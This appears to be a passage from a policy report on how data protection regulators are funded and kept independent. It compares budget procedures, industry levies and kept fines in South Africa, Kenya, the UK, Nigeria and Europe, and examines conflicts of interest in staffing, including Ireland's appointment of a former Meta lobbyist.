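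The budget papers show how much the executive does before and after that vote. Parliament votes on the justice ministry's budget as a whole, not on the Regulator's share separately. The department then transfers R140.3 million to the Regulator, about half a percent of the ministry's R26.3 billion. In 2026 the justice minister briefed the responsible committee on the priorities behind the whole budget on 28 April, and the Regulator briefed it on 5 May (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

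The government has listed the Regulator as a national public entity, which the Regulator's plan describes as a welcome step towards administrative independence. But under the Public Finance Management Act, the country's general law on public money, such an entity must submit its annual budget to the responsible minister for approval. It also needs the Treasury's permission to keep a surplus.

Parliament therefore determines the amount in law, but the executive largely shapes the proposal, pays out the money and approves the budget. The Regulator still relies on the justice department for some of its systems, and lists the lack of its own finance and procurement systems as a weakness. South Africa meets the wording better than the purpose of Greenleaf's criterion that someone outside the executive should determine a DPA's resources.

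### What European authorities reported

In 2024, FRA published the findings from its 70 interviews. It usually spoke to three people at each authority: the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and one who handled complaints, investigations or fines. Five authorities provided fewer than three interviewees.

The interviews were confidential, and FRA did not check what people told it. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of problems authorities face, but weaker evidence of how severe they are. At two authorities, for example, legal officers said a lack of resources prevented some investigations, while their managers considered the resources sufficient.

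The large majority reported that budgets had grown after the GDPR took effect but had not kept up with the workload. The European Commission's first review of the GDPR had found that the authorities' combined budgets across the European Economic Area rose by 49% and their staff by 42%. One official told FRA that complaints to their authority had increased by 80% in two years. An authority whose budget rose by 49% while its complaints rose by 80% would have 17% less money for each complaint.

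In European Data Protection Board surveys, 20 authorities also considered their funding insufficient in 2023, and 23 considered themselves understaffed, down from 24 in 2022. In FRA's interviews, officials from only six countries thought their authority had enough staff. In two countries, the shortage of resources and high travel costs restricted investigations to the capital.

FRA's findings on budget procedure matter more for independence. In most member states the authority must submit its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry for approval. The ministry may not control how the authority divides the money, but it can reduce the total. In one country that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data. A few officials pointed out that if the authority never investigated the ministry, people might suspect a conflict of interest whether or not there was one.

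Some authorities also had trouble with the later stages. In two countries the annual allocation took about two years to arrive, much longer than the delays in Kenya. At one authority, officials worried that the justice ministry had to approve the director's leave, promotions and business trips. One official gave the hypothetical example of the ministry refusing a trip to a European meeting after the authority had ruled against the ministry. A ministry could punish an authority in this way without changing its total budget.

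Besides seeking more money, an authority can speed up its work by simplifying its procedures. Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures and removed unnecessary steps, and the time it took to handle a case fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. A finance ministry can fairly ask an authority to try this before requesting more staff, but the ministry shouldn't be the only judge of whether the authority has done enough.

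### Telling starvation from austerity

A government that wants to weaken a regulator will rarely admit it and can instead say it is saving public money. Mexico's president used the cost of INAI as an argument for abolishing it. But regulators can also portray any disappointing budget as an attack. Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish an attempt to weaken a regulator from ordinary budget restraint.

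The most useful check on a budget cut is to compare it with cuts to similar bodies. If a government cuts its DPA's budget by 12% and those of its other small regulators by an average of 4%, the 8-point difference needs an explanation. The comparison should include bodies paid through the same ministry and adjust for one-off items, such as a new office. Late payments should be compared in the same way, because a ministry that pays everyone late is probably short of cash or badly run.

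A sudden budget cut after an investigation of the government is more suspicious than one that had been planned for years. In 2023, South Africa's Regulator fined the justice department, which passes on the Regulator's funding, R5 million. Two years later the Regulator's budget rose by 22.4%, so there is no sign of lasting retaliation. The slower growth planned after that fits a national budget that the Parliament of South Africa describes as combining modest economic growth with spending restraint.

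Kenya's figures also look more like a general shortage than a punishment. The first nine transfers in 2024/25 were each exactly one twelfth of the state grant that parliament had originally approved. The Office then received additional money during the year, even though the government was cutting spending widely after protests forced it to withdraw tax increases. This evidence is not conclusive without the payment dates and budgets of other bodies under the ICT ministry.

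Workload also matters, because a budget can become inadequate without being cut. If parliament gives a DPA new duties but no more money, it has less to spend on its old ones. Officials told FRA that this had happened with new EU laws on border databases. In four countries, the people in charge of the budget had refused an increase because they believed the authority's tasks had not changed.

Such refusals may come from ignorance rather than hostility or a lack of money. FRA heard that some finance ministries saw data protection as an obstacle to innovation or as a source of no revenue. An authority may be able to persuade these ministries, and some had obtained more money through intense campaigning. But campaigning weakens an authority's independence, because it has to seek favours from politicians whose departments and parties it supervises.

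An independent review of the workload can take some of the politics out of the dispute. The Dutch justice ministry commissioned three studies, which confirmed that the country's data protection authority was short of money. A 2021 audit by Lithuania's justice ministry found that the authority there needed twice as many staff. These findings are more credible because they were inconvenient for the ministries that ordered the reviews. A statute could require the state auditor to carry out a review every few years, so that reviews don't depend on a ministry's goodwill.

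The reason an authority is short of money matters less to someone drafting a law than to a journalist or a court, because an authority with no money for investigations can't protect anyone. As in the German case, the drafter should remove the opportunity for pressure.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget line | Makes the amount visible and stops a ministry from quietly using the money elsewhere | The amount can still be too low, and the cash can still be late |
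| Direct submission to parliament | Lets members see the original request | The majority can still vote for less |
| Multi-year settlement | Prevents a cut straight after an unwelcome decision | Inflation and new tasks reduce its value |
| Fixed payment dates | Prevents the ministry from using delays as pressure | Does nothing about the amount |
| Independent workload review | Gives parliament a neutral estimate of the need | The government can ignore it |

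A separate budget line is the easiest safeguard to introduce. FRA recommends that states consider one because it makes an authority's funding visible. But it is weak on its own. In South Africa, the Information Regulator's allocation is public, but its money still passes through the justice department.

Direct submission addresses the first of the four decisions. Spain's authority drafts its own proposal, which gives it more freedom than a ministry-written figure would, but it has to negotiate the proposal with the ministry responsible for taxes before it goes into the state budget. Kenya's constitution goes further for the courts. The judiciary sends its estimates to the National Assembly, and the approved money goes directly into the judiciary's own fund. Applying the same rule to the Data Commissioner would remove the ICT ministry from both the request and the payment.

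Such a rule can also take years to implement. Kenya's constitution dates from 2010, but its judiciary fund began operating only in 2022. Parliament has a conflict of interest when it sets the budget, because parties hold data on voters and may resent an investigation. The UK's Electoral Commission submits its budget estimates to a committee of members of parliament instead of a minister, but ministers sit on that committee. A law could reduce this problem by giving the opposition half the seats and requiring the committee to publish its reasons for any budget cut.

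A country that wants to keep the finance ministry's role could let the regulator send its budget request to parliament and the ministry on the same day. The ministry could still propose a lower figure, since it has to balance the regulator's needs against those of hospitals and schools. But members of parliament would see both figures and could ask about the difference.

A multi-year budget settlement protects a regulator from sudden retaliation, but only if it is binding. A regulator whose budget is fixed for five years can fine a ministry in the second year without risking its funding for the third. South Africa publishes figures for three years ahead, but Parliament appropriates the money annually, so the later figures are plans that a government can change.

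Such a settlement also needs to rise with prices. If the amount is frozen for five years and inflation is 5% a year, the money for the fifth year will buy 18% less than the money for the first. The settlement should also allow for more work, for example by reopening automatically when parliament gives the regulator a new law to enforce. It shouldn't end at the same time as the head's term, or the government could bargain over the budget and the appointment together.

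Fixed payment dates cost the state almost nothing and would have solved the problem recorded in Kenya's accounts. The law could oblige the Treasury to pay one twelfth of the budget directly to the regulator on the first working day of each month. If parliament hadn't yet passed a budget, payments could continue at the previous year's rate. The EU has a similar rule for its own budget. A government short of cash may still miss a date, but it would be breaking the law, and the regulator could take it to court.

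The rules should also let the regulator move money between salaries, travel and legal costs without asking a ministry. The state auditor can check the results afterwards. The regulator should also be allowed to carry over a modest sum, perhaps 5% of its budget, into the next year. Otherwise it permanently loses money that arrives too late to spend before the year ends.

Direct submission and fixed payment dates seem the most valuable for a new oversight body, because they remove the ministry's private influence over the budget request and the release of cash. A multi-year settlement is worth adding once the body has a few years of accounts. Before then nobody knows what its work costs, as the estimates in Kenya showed. A settlement based on the first year's budget there could have tied the Data Commissioner to KSh 11 million a year until 2025. Large legal costs are best kept outside the settlement,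 in a reserve that the regulator can draw on when a company or ministry challenges its decisions. Without a reserve, the regulator would have to fund a long lawsuit from the same money as its other investigations, a risk illustrated by South Africa's R1.9 million for legal services.

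## Using fees, levies and fines

An oversight body can also raise money from the organisations it regulates. A government can shrink an appropriation in one budget vote, whereas a fee fixed in law keeps coming in until somebody changes the law. But the body's income then depends on how many organisations pay, who sets the rate and, if it keeps the fines it imposes, how its cases end. "Industry funding" covers four instruments with different incentives:

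| Instrument | What triggers payment | What the authority comes to depend on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Joining the authority's register | Persuading or forcing organisations to register | Kenya, Nigeria |
| Levy scaled to size | Being a regulated organisation | Whoever sets the rate, and the largest payers if there are few | UK, in three size bands |
| Charge for a service | Asking for an approval or training | Customers who come back | Portugal, Luxembourg |
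| Kept fine | Breaking the law | Finding violations and winning appeals | Hungary, Gabon |

### What authorities told the Council of Europe

*Report on the Funding of Data Protection Authorities* (Pozzo di Borgo, 2021) analysed a questionnaire for the Council of Europe. The questionnaire drew 57 replies, 54 of them from ministries and national authorities, plus 43 from regional authorities in Germany and Switzerland. Every national authority received money from the state budget except the UK's, which paid for its data protection work entirely from a levy.

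Where authorities had other income, it was usually small. Fees made up 1% of the Luxembourg authority's budget in 2018. Portugal changed its law in 2019, partly in response to budget cuts, so that its authority could charge for work such as examining codes of conduct. Most authorities that could legally accept donations said they received none. Fines normally went to the treasury, but Hungary's authority kept them, Portugal's kept 40% and Gabon's kept 60%.

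The replies show that industry funding was rare in Europe, but they don't show whether it works less well than an appropriation. African laws are more permissive. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* found that 22 of 36 countries let the authority receive outside funding or earn its own income, and 24 provided money from the state budget.

Charges for services need some care even when they raise little money, because an authority that earns money from approving codes of conduct has a reason to please applicants. A fixed fee, payable in advance whether or not the authority approves the code, removes most of that incentive.

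### The UK's data protection fee

Organisations in the UK that decide how to use personal data must pay an annual fee unless they are exempt. Exemptions cover routine uses such as staff administration and accounts, and the work of judges and elected representatives. Public bodies also pay, and their fee band depends only on their staff numbers. The *Data Protection (Charges and Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) set the current rates, which took effect on 17 February 2025.

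| Tier | Who pays | Old fee | Current fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 staff or £632,000 turnover; charities of any size | £40 | £52 |
| 2 | Up to 250 staff or £36 million turnover | £60 | £78 |
| 3 | Larger organisations | £2,900 | £3,763 |

The fee brought in £98.0 million in 2025/26, a third more than the year before, according to the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026). The regulator's total income was £111.9 million, including £7.9 million from the government for work outside data protection, such as freedom of information, and £4.4 million in fines that the regulator kept.

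About 1.1 million organisations, 90% of payers, are in tier 1, according to the UK government's *Data protection fee regime* (2025). Allowing for the £5 direct debit discount, tier 1 brings in roughly £54 million and tier 2 perhaps £8 million. That leaves about £36 million, over a third of the total, from tier 3, which contains only about 1% of payers.

A single tier 3 fee is about 0.004% of the regulator's fee income, so no company can pressure the regulator by threatening to withhold it. Some organisations reasonably complained that it is unfair for a firm just over the threshold to pay the same as the largest companies in the country. But a steeper scale would make the regulator more dependent on a few technology companies, which are the ones it most needs to be able to fine.

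The weakness of the UK's system is that a minister sets the rates. The UK government's *Data protection fee regime* (2024) explains that the law requires the minister to consider whether the fees cover the regulator's costs, but not to ensure that they do. The rates stayed the same from May 2018 to February 2025. Retail prices rose by 38.5% over roughly that period, so by the end a £40 fee bought what £29 had bought at the start. Growth in the number of payers, from about 739,000 in March 2020 to some 1.2 million, softened the effect.

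Payers also influenced the new rates. The government proposed an increase of 37.2%, received 103 responses to its consultation and settled on 29.8%, citing the pressures that payers had described. The difference is worth £5 million to £6 million a year. Many payers complaining to a minister apparently won a reduction that no single payer could have won by refusing to pay.

A levy doesn't completely insulate a regulator from the state budget. In the year that fee income jumped, the government's contribution fell from £17.1 million to £7.9 million, leaving total income up 20%. The accounts don't link the fall to the rise in fee income, but they record that the regulator returned £0.9 million of its grant because its finances were better than expected.

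Secure income does not guarantee enforcement either. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, the lawyer David Erdos (2025) described a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation and noted that the regulator had issued no enforcement notices under the UK's version of the GDPR that year. Its fee income was then £73.8 million, far more than the whole budget of Kenya's or South Africa's regulator.

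### Registration and filing fees in Nigeria and Kenya

Nigeria relies more heavily on regulated organisations for funding. Section 19 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gives the Data Protection Commission its own fund, into which it may pay all the "levies, fees, penalties, and fines" it collects. It also provides for a start-up grant in two instalments a year apart. The federal government's main account provides only 20% of the grant, while the telecoms regulator and NITDA, which used to enforce data protection, provide 40% each. The section mentions no annual appropriation after that.

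The Commission can set its own fees for organisations "of major importance", a category that depends on factors such as how much data they handle. Many of them also pay to file an annual compliance audit. Templars' *Client Alert Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026) lists a filing fee of ₦100,000 for organisations in one class with data on fewer than 2,500 people and ₦200,000 for those with up to 5,000. Late filers may pay up to 50% more. Those that fail to file can be fined ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is greater.

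Reports disagree on the Commission's total income. On 2 February 2026, *NDPC says Nigeria's data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion* (Akintaro, 2026) put fees and sanctions at over ₦5.2 billion, nearly US$4 million. Two days later, *DATA GOVERNANCE* (Osuagwu, 2026) gave ₦7.2 billion for registrations, compliance income and fines. Both figures appear to be totals since the Commission began, and neither article breaks them down. Even the lower one is well above the ₦1.4 billion that Technology Times reported in 2024.

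It is also unclear how much of this money the Commission keeps. Akintaro describes it as a contribution to federal revenue, and the commissioner, Vincent Olatunji, called registration fees "revenue to the government" in allAfrica's *Nigeria Generated $1.5m From Data Protection in Two Years* (2025). Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with section 19. They may reflect a general Nigerian law that requires many federal bodies to hand over four fifths of any operating surplus. Published accounts of payments into and out of the fund would settle the question.

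The Commission could collect far more. Olatunji counted 41,000 filings and registrations in 2026, less than 5% of what he expected, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. That implies he expected more than 800,000, although he didn't explain how he calculated that figure. If it is roughly right, the organisations that obey the law are paying to supervise a much larger number that don't. An authority in this position has good reason to look for unregistered firms, but it may spend too much time collecting fees and too little investigating what registered firms do with data.

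Registration fees supplement the state appropriation that funds the work of Kenya's Data Commissioner. Regulations from 2021 set the fees at KSh 4,000 for small organisations, charities and public bodies, KSh 16,000 for medium-sized firms and KSh 40,000 for large ones, with cheaper renewals every two years. In 2023/24 they made up about 5.5% of the Office's combined income from fees and the state. This is too little to keep the Office running if the Treasury withholds its grant, but it could pay for some inspections while the Office waits for a late transfer.

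### Do kept fines distort enforcement?

An authority that keeps its fines may pursue companies that can pay, even when a poor hospital or a government department has done more harm. It may also settle for too little to get the money sooner. But if all fines go to the treasury, the authority pays for every difficult case and gets nothing back when it wins.

The settlement problem is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an authority has fined a company £10 million, and the company offers to pay £4 million to end the case. If the authority refuses, it must spend £1 million defending the fine in court, with a 60% chance of winning. For the state as a whole, going to court is worth 0.6 × £10 million − £1 million = £5 million on average, which is more than the offer. The authority's own finances can look quite different:

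| What the authority keeps | Average result of going to court | Result of settling | Better for its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fine | £5.0 million | £4.0 million | Court |
| 40% of the fine | £1.4 million | £1.6 million | Settling |
| Nothing | −£1.0 million | £0 | Settling |
| Its legal costs, win or lose | £0 | £0 | No difference |

Sending every fine to the treasury therefore doesn't remove the authority's temptation to settle, and in this example makes it stronger. If the authority keeps the whole fine, it has the same financial interest as the state, but it still has a reason to prefer rich targets. Paying its legal costs from a pool of past fines avoids both problems, so the authority can decide on the merits whether a court ruling is worth having.

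The UK's arrangement is close to that last option. Since 2022 the regulator has been able to keep up to £7.5 million a year to cover legal costs, subject to outside audit. In 2025/26 it kept £4.4 million and secured £18.7 million for the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account. The incentive to fine remains, but the cap and audit stop the regulator from growing by fining more.

There is little direct evidence on how keeping fines affects data protection authorities. The closest good evidence comes from American police forces that may keep property they seize. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in 2007 that local governments cut police budgets in response to seizures, and that police responded to the gain that remained after those cuts. This partly justifies both the worry that keeping the money changes how an enforcement body behaves and the worry that governments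 will offset it with budget cuts.

The UK and Nigerian figures show no obvious rush to impose fines. The UK regulator kept £1.5 million in 2024/25, the year of weak enforcement that Erdos criticised. By February 2026 Nigeria's Commission had concluded 246 investigations, which led to 11 major enforcement actions. These figures can't show whether either authority chose cases for their financial value.

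Settlements can also bring an authority benefits other than cash. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that in a 2025 settlement with Nigeria, Meta agreed to support a two-year programme that includes awareness campaigns, research and training. The Commission says the settlement doesn't limit its powers. But the research may cover platform governance and AI, in which Meta has a large commercial interest. The Commission also has to work with the company while still supervising it. A cash payment would have let the Commission or parliament choose the projects.

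### When one fine makes up half the income

Keeping fines also makes an authority's income erratic. Suppose an authority collects £10 million a year in fees and, in the first year, keeps a £10 million fine that a company has paid but is appealing. How much its income varies depends on whether it can spend the fine immediately or has to wait for the appeal to end and then spread the money over five years.

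| Year | What happens | Available if it spends the fine at once | Available if it waits and spreads the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company pays and appeals | £20 million | £10 million |
| 2 | No other large fine | £10 million | £10 million |
| 3, if the fine stands | The appeal fails | £10 million | £12 million |
| 3, if the fine falls | The authority repays £10 million | £0 | £10 million |

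An authority that hired staff based on its first-year income would have to halve its spending in the second year. If it then lost the appeal, the repayment would use up a whole year of fees. It would know this when deciding how hard to defend the fine and whether to risk another large case.

Real fines can be almost as concentrated. The UK regulator imposed £33.8 million in data protection fines in 2025/26, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). A single fine of more than £14 million against Reddit made up over 40% of the total, and £18.3 million was still under appeal in July 2026. In Nigeria, fines of ₦766.2 million on the broadcaster MultiChoice and ₦555.8 million on Fidelity Bank would together equal a quarter of the lower estimate of the Commission's income. The UK regulator couldn't predict even the small share of fines it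 keeps, which came to more than twice the £1.8 million it had budgeted.

### When industry money gives industry no lever

Industry funding does little to compromise a regulator's independence when the law makes the charge compulsory and sets its rate, many firms pay it, and no payer can choose or dismiss the regulator.

Voluntary funding does not protect a regulator's independence, because the payer can stop. Open Access Data Centres, a data-centre company, paid for part of the Nigerian Commission's privacy week in 2026, and its marketing manager used the event to promote storing data inside Nigeria, the service the company sells. The sum may have been trivial, but a regulator that hopes for the same sponsor next year has a reason not to offend it. The Nigerian Act permits gifts as long as their conditions are consistent with the Commission's functions.

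Setting the rate by law protects the regulator only if the law also keeps the rate up to date. Parliament could link it to inflation, require a review of costs every three years, and make the minister publish reasons for any lower figure. Nigeria avoids a ministerial freeze by letting the Commission set its own fees, but the Commission can then raise its income by charging more to organisations that can't refuse to pay. A ceiling in the statute would limit that power. The minister also has some influence, because section 60 of the Act requires the Commission to follow general policy directives, which could include keeping fees low.

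A regulator funded by only a few payers can lose a large share of its income if one leaves the country, goes bankrupt or challenges the charge in court. If five firms pay equal amounts, losing one cuts the regulator's income by 20%, compared with 0.1% if 1,000 firms pay equally. This is a problem for any levy on a handful of AI developers.

Keeping payers out of appointments is hard because governments are payers too. In the UK, departments pay the data protection fee and ministers help to choose the regulator's leadership. The departments' fees are too small to matter, so the risk comes from the ministers' power of appointment. In Nigeria, the private sector has one of the seven seats on the Commission's Governing Council, which approves the Commission's plans and financial reports. The person in that seat could work for a company that pays the Commission's fees. The Act requires members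 to disclose such interests, but reserving the seat for someone who doesn't work for a regulated company would be safer.

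## Hiring staff and preventing conflicts of interest

The head of a data protection authority signs its decisions, but the staff sort the complaints, question companies and write the first drafts. Anyone who controls the staff's careers can influence a case without contacting the head. Private interests, such as shares, loyalty to a former employer or the hope of a future job, can also influence staff and commissioners without anyone giving an order.

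### Who chooses and directs the staff

Article 52(5) of the GDPR gives a data protection authority the right to choose and direct its own staff. The staff of Austria's authority were officials of the Federal Chancellery, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this overlap left the authority open to suspicion of partiality, whether or not anyone in the Chancellery took advantage of it.

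Kenya's Data Commissioner appoints staff in consultation with the Public Service Commission (PSC), which also has a role in the commissioner's own appointment and removal. This gives the commissioner several reasons to stay on good terms with the PSC, even though the PSC holds files on job applicants and is subject to the data protection law the commissioner enforces. Consulting the PSC is still safer than consulting the ICT ministry, because the PSC is a constitutional body outside the government.

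South Africa's Information Regulator consults the finance minister when it appoints staff. The state pays their salaries, so the minister has a legitimate interest in the total wage bill, but the Regulator could settle that total once a year in its budget. The rule on outside work is harder to defend. Full-time members need the justice minister's consent for other paid work, so the minister can grant or refuse a personal benefit to someone who may be investigating the justice department.

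The GDPR has no such role for a minister. It forbids incompatible work outright. Abdulrauf suggests that breaking this rule is arguably serious misconduct, for which a state may dismiss a member. Someone still has to decide which jobs are incompatible, and in South Africa an ethics office or a parliamentary committee could do that.

Some European authorities don't fully control hiring either. Officials in several countries told FRA that they had to recruit through general public service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. Having to train new employees on the job made the authorities' work slower and worse. However, central competitions make it harder for a head to hire friends. An authority could gain more control over hiring and keep that safeguard if it wrote the job description and chose most of the panel, while the central service checked that the procedure was fair.

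In 2022 Belgium's government proposed a law that would have indirectly reduced the DPA's control over its staff by requiring it to use a shared service centre for personnel, IT, information security, finance and procurement. The EDPB (2022), the board on which the EU's national DPAs sit, warned the Belgian parliament and government that this might conflict with Article 52(5). The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Opinion on preliminary draft law amending the Act of 3 December 2017* objected that several of the authority's employees would move to the centre. It also said that the authority's requests for more staff had largely failed, even though the national Court of Audit and an outside study had supported them.

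A small authority can reasonably share a payroll office, but sharing IT and personnel departments is riskier because IT staff may be able to open case files and personnel staff help decide who gets hired or disciplined. An authority could buy such services under a contract it can end, while handling recruitment and its case files itself.

### Ireland appoints a former Meta lobbyist

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for Meta and many other technology companies with European headquarters there. In September 2025, Minister Jim O'Callaghan announced the appointment of Niamh Sweeney as the third commissioner, for five years from 13 October (Government of Ireland, *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection*). She joined Des Hogan, the chair, and Dale Sunderland.

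Sweeney had lobbied for Facebook in Ireland and then run WhatsApp's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta owns both Facebook and WhatsApp. She later led communications at the payments company Stripe, whose chief executive sits on Meta's board. Her last job before the DPC was at Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises technology companies on public policy.

Accounts differ on when she stopped working for Meta, which matters for any rule on conflicts. A summary on the web page of EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) states that she lobbied for Meta until August 2024. But PPC Land's *Former Meta executive becomes data protection commissioner*, which used her LinkedIn profile, reports that she left WhatsApp in October 2021 and worked at Milltown from January 2023 to August 2025. By these dates, she joined the DPC about four years after leaving Meta, but only two months after leaving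 a firm that advises the technology industry.

The Public Appointments Service, which recruits for senior state posts, ran an open competition and recommended her to the government. *Complaint to EC on appointment of data protection commissioner* (O'Shea, 2025), which draws on a Politico investigation, reports that the service had assembled a five-person selection panel. One member was Leo Moore, head of the technology group at the law firm William Fry, who has advised large technology and social media companies. A rival candidate complained that Moore's place on the panel was a conflict of interest.

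### The objections and the replies

On 14 October, the day after Sweeney started, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and 40 other organisations wrote to Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner and a former Irish finance minister. They asked the European Commission to assess whether the DPC could still be independent, explain what it would do if not, and develop EU-wide safeguards, including limits on moves between industry and regulators (EDRi, 2025). They also complained that the DPC rarely investigated large companies and often made important decisions only under pressure from other authorities.

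A second letter went to the Irish prime minister about a week later. ECPMF's *Open Letter* (2025), with 44 signatories, demanded a new selection process and an independent review of the original process.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group that had signed both letters, then made a formal complaint to the European Commission. The complaint relied on the GDPR's articles on independence and appointment and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). According to O'Shea, one of the ICCL's main points was that the selection panel had no technical expert and lacked data protection expertise. Another was that Sweeney had two degrees in journalism and that her only stated legal or technical training was a 27-hour diploma in data protection.

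The ICCL also worried that Sweeney might still hold Meta stock options or have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Another former Meta lobbyist, Sarah Wynn-Williams, is under such an agreement. The ICCL did not claim that Sweeney had signed one, but a commissioner who had could hardly supervise Meta.

The Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the process and pointed to the open competition (Irish Examiner, *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). This doesn't answer the complaint about the panel, since an open competition can still have a panel member with a conflict of interest.

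The DPC welcomed the appointment. According to The Irish Times' *Privacy groups assail appointment of ex-tech lobbyist to Irish tech regulator* (2025), people inside the DPC thought Sweeney's experience would help it understand how the big firms think and operate. Hogan denied there was a conflict of interest, noting that she had also been a journalist and a government adviser. He said she would stay out of any decisions about Meta and Stripe (Davies, 2025, *Ireland’s data protection chief says ‘we can’t be doing enough’*).

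Sweeney described the arrangement somewhat differently at a conference in 2026 (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*). She said she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe and "related matters that occurred or arose" while she worked there (2015 to 2021 for Meta and 2021 to 2022 for Stripe). It is unclear whether those dates limit the whole promise or only the part about related matters. If they limit all of it, she could decide a case about something Meta did in 2025. Neither version mentions Milltown's clients, although Milltown was her last employer before the appointment.

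### What the European Commission did

European Commission spokesman Guillaume Mercier said the Commission was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*. Johnny Ryan of the ICCL replied that the Commission had acted against Belgium "for exactly this kind of behaviour".

The Belgian case supports Ryan's view of the Commission's powers more than it supports the merits of his complaint. In 2021 the Commission began proceedings because some members of Belgium's DPA reported to a committee that depended on the government, had worked on the government's COVID-19 contact tracing, or sat on a state information security committee. When the members stayed in place, the Commission took the next formal step towards a court case, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission questions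 independence of Belgium's Data Protection Authority*. By April 2022 the dispute had ended, as the EDPB noted in its letter to Belgium.

The Commission can't choose or dismiss an Irish commissioner, but it can take Ireland to court if it thinks an appointment breaches the GDPR. Winning would be harder than in Belgium, because Sweeney's ties were to industry and in the past, while the Belgian ties were mostly current and to the government. The GDPR has rules on members' other jobs during and after their term, but none on earlier employment. The judgments requiring authorities to be "above all suspicion of partiality" concerned links with governments, so the EU's court would have to extend them to cover past ties to industry.

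RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission* reported that the ICCL had misread a letter about another of its complaints. The mistake briefly made it seem, in November 2025, that the Commission was asking Ireland about the appointment. There is no public sign that the Commission has acted on the appointment since.

Ireland has made a similar choice for another regulator. In November 2026 it named Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive and police communications chief, as online safety commissioner, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* (2026). Coimisiún na Meán's *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* (2026), from the media regulator she is joining, praised her experience in the public sector and "the online world". She had taken Twitter, now X, to court and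 settled the case in 2022. Former employees can hold a grudge against a company as well as feel loyal to it, and either is a reason for them to stay out of cases involving that company.

### Is industry experience worth the suspicion?

Few people understand how a large platform makes decisions about personal data, and most who do learned by working for one. Niamh Sweeney, who moved from a technology company to a regulator, argues that her skills complement her colleagues' and wants more people from industry to join regulators. A former colleague of hers made a similar case in the Irish Examiner article *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*.

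Earlier Irish commissioners also had ties to organisations they supervised. The solicitor Simon McGarr told RTÉ that they all came from the public sector, which the DPC supervises too. Barring everyone who has worked for a supervised organisation would leave very few qualified candidates.

But the kind of experience matters. An engineer who built an advertising system can tell investigators which logs to ask for. A lobbyist knows how the company argues with regulators, which is useful but more common. Recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has an interest, also removes much of the benefit of industry experience. Sweeney presumably knows Meta better than any other company the DPC regulates, but she has promised not to decide Meta's cases.

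The suspicion is harmful even if she never favours anyone, and there is no evidence that she has. Meta has been one of the DPC's main opponents in court, and the DPC has fined it well over €1 billion in total, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. If the DPC now settles a case with Meta on reasonable terms, complainants will wonder why, and her absence from the vote may not reassure them. An authority can get much of the same knowledge by hiring people from industry as investigators or advisers, who don't make the final decisions. That seems the better choice when one company accounts for so much of the authority's most important work.

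### What the available rules would have prevented

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Would it have stopped Sweeney's appointment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on shareholdings | Profiting from a decision through the share price | Loyalty, relatives' shares, hopes of a job | No, she could have sold any shares |
| Bar on certain backgrounds | Appointing people from the listed jobs | Similar jobs that the list omits | Yes, if it listed lobbying for regulated firms |
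| Cooling-off period before service | Appointing people with recent ties | Older ties | Only if it covered consultancies |
| Cooling-off period after service | Rewarding an official with a quick job offer | An offer for later | No |
| Recusal | Deciding a former employer's case | General guidance and priorities | No |
| Publication of interests | Hiding a conflict | The conflict itself | No |

African instruments contain the clearest shareholding bans. The Malabo Convention bars anyone who owns shares in information and communication technology businesses from serving on a DPA, and the 2010 data protection act of the West African bloc ECOWAS has nearly the same rule. Both cover a commissioner with shares in a telephone company, but not one with shares in a bank or a private hospital, which may hold more sensitive data. Neither mentions stock options, which give a right to buy shares later.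 Since a DPA regulates almost every company, a simpler rule would let members hold only broad investment funds.

Excluding candidates with certain backgrounds can protect a regulator from the state as well as from industry. South Africa's Act excludes serving public servants, members of parliament and party officials from the Information Regulator, but has no similar bar for industry. Because the bar on public servants applies only to those still serving, a candidate can resign from a ministry shortly before the appointment and still be eligible.

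A cooling-off period, which sets a minimum gap between working for a regulated firm and working for its regulator, deals with that problem. In Sweeney's case, who the rule covered would have mattered more than how long it lasted. A three-year gap counted from her departure from Meta would not have ruled her out, but even a six-month gap would have if it covered consultants to regulated firms. The rule should therefore cover lobbyists, consultants and outside lawyers who worked on a regulated firm's behalf, and the same test should apply to members of the selection panel.

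Officials may go easy on a firm they hope to work for later. Sweeney said she is subject to Ireland's lobbying act, which restricts certain senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a year. A wider ban would protect the authority better, but it may stop specialists from working in their own field. If it does, the state should pay part of their salary during the ban, or good candidates may not apply. Officials should also have to report any job talks with a regulated firm immediately and stop working on its cases.

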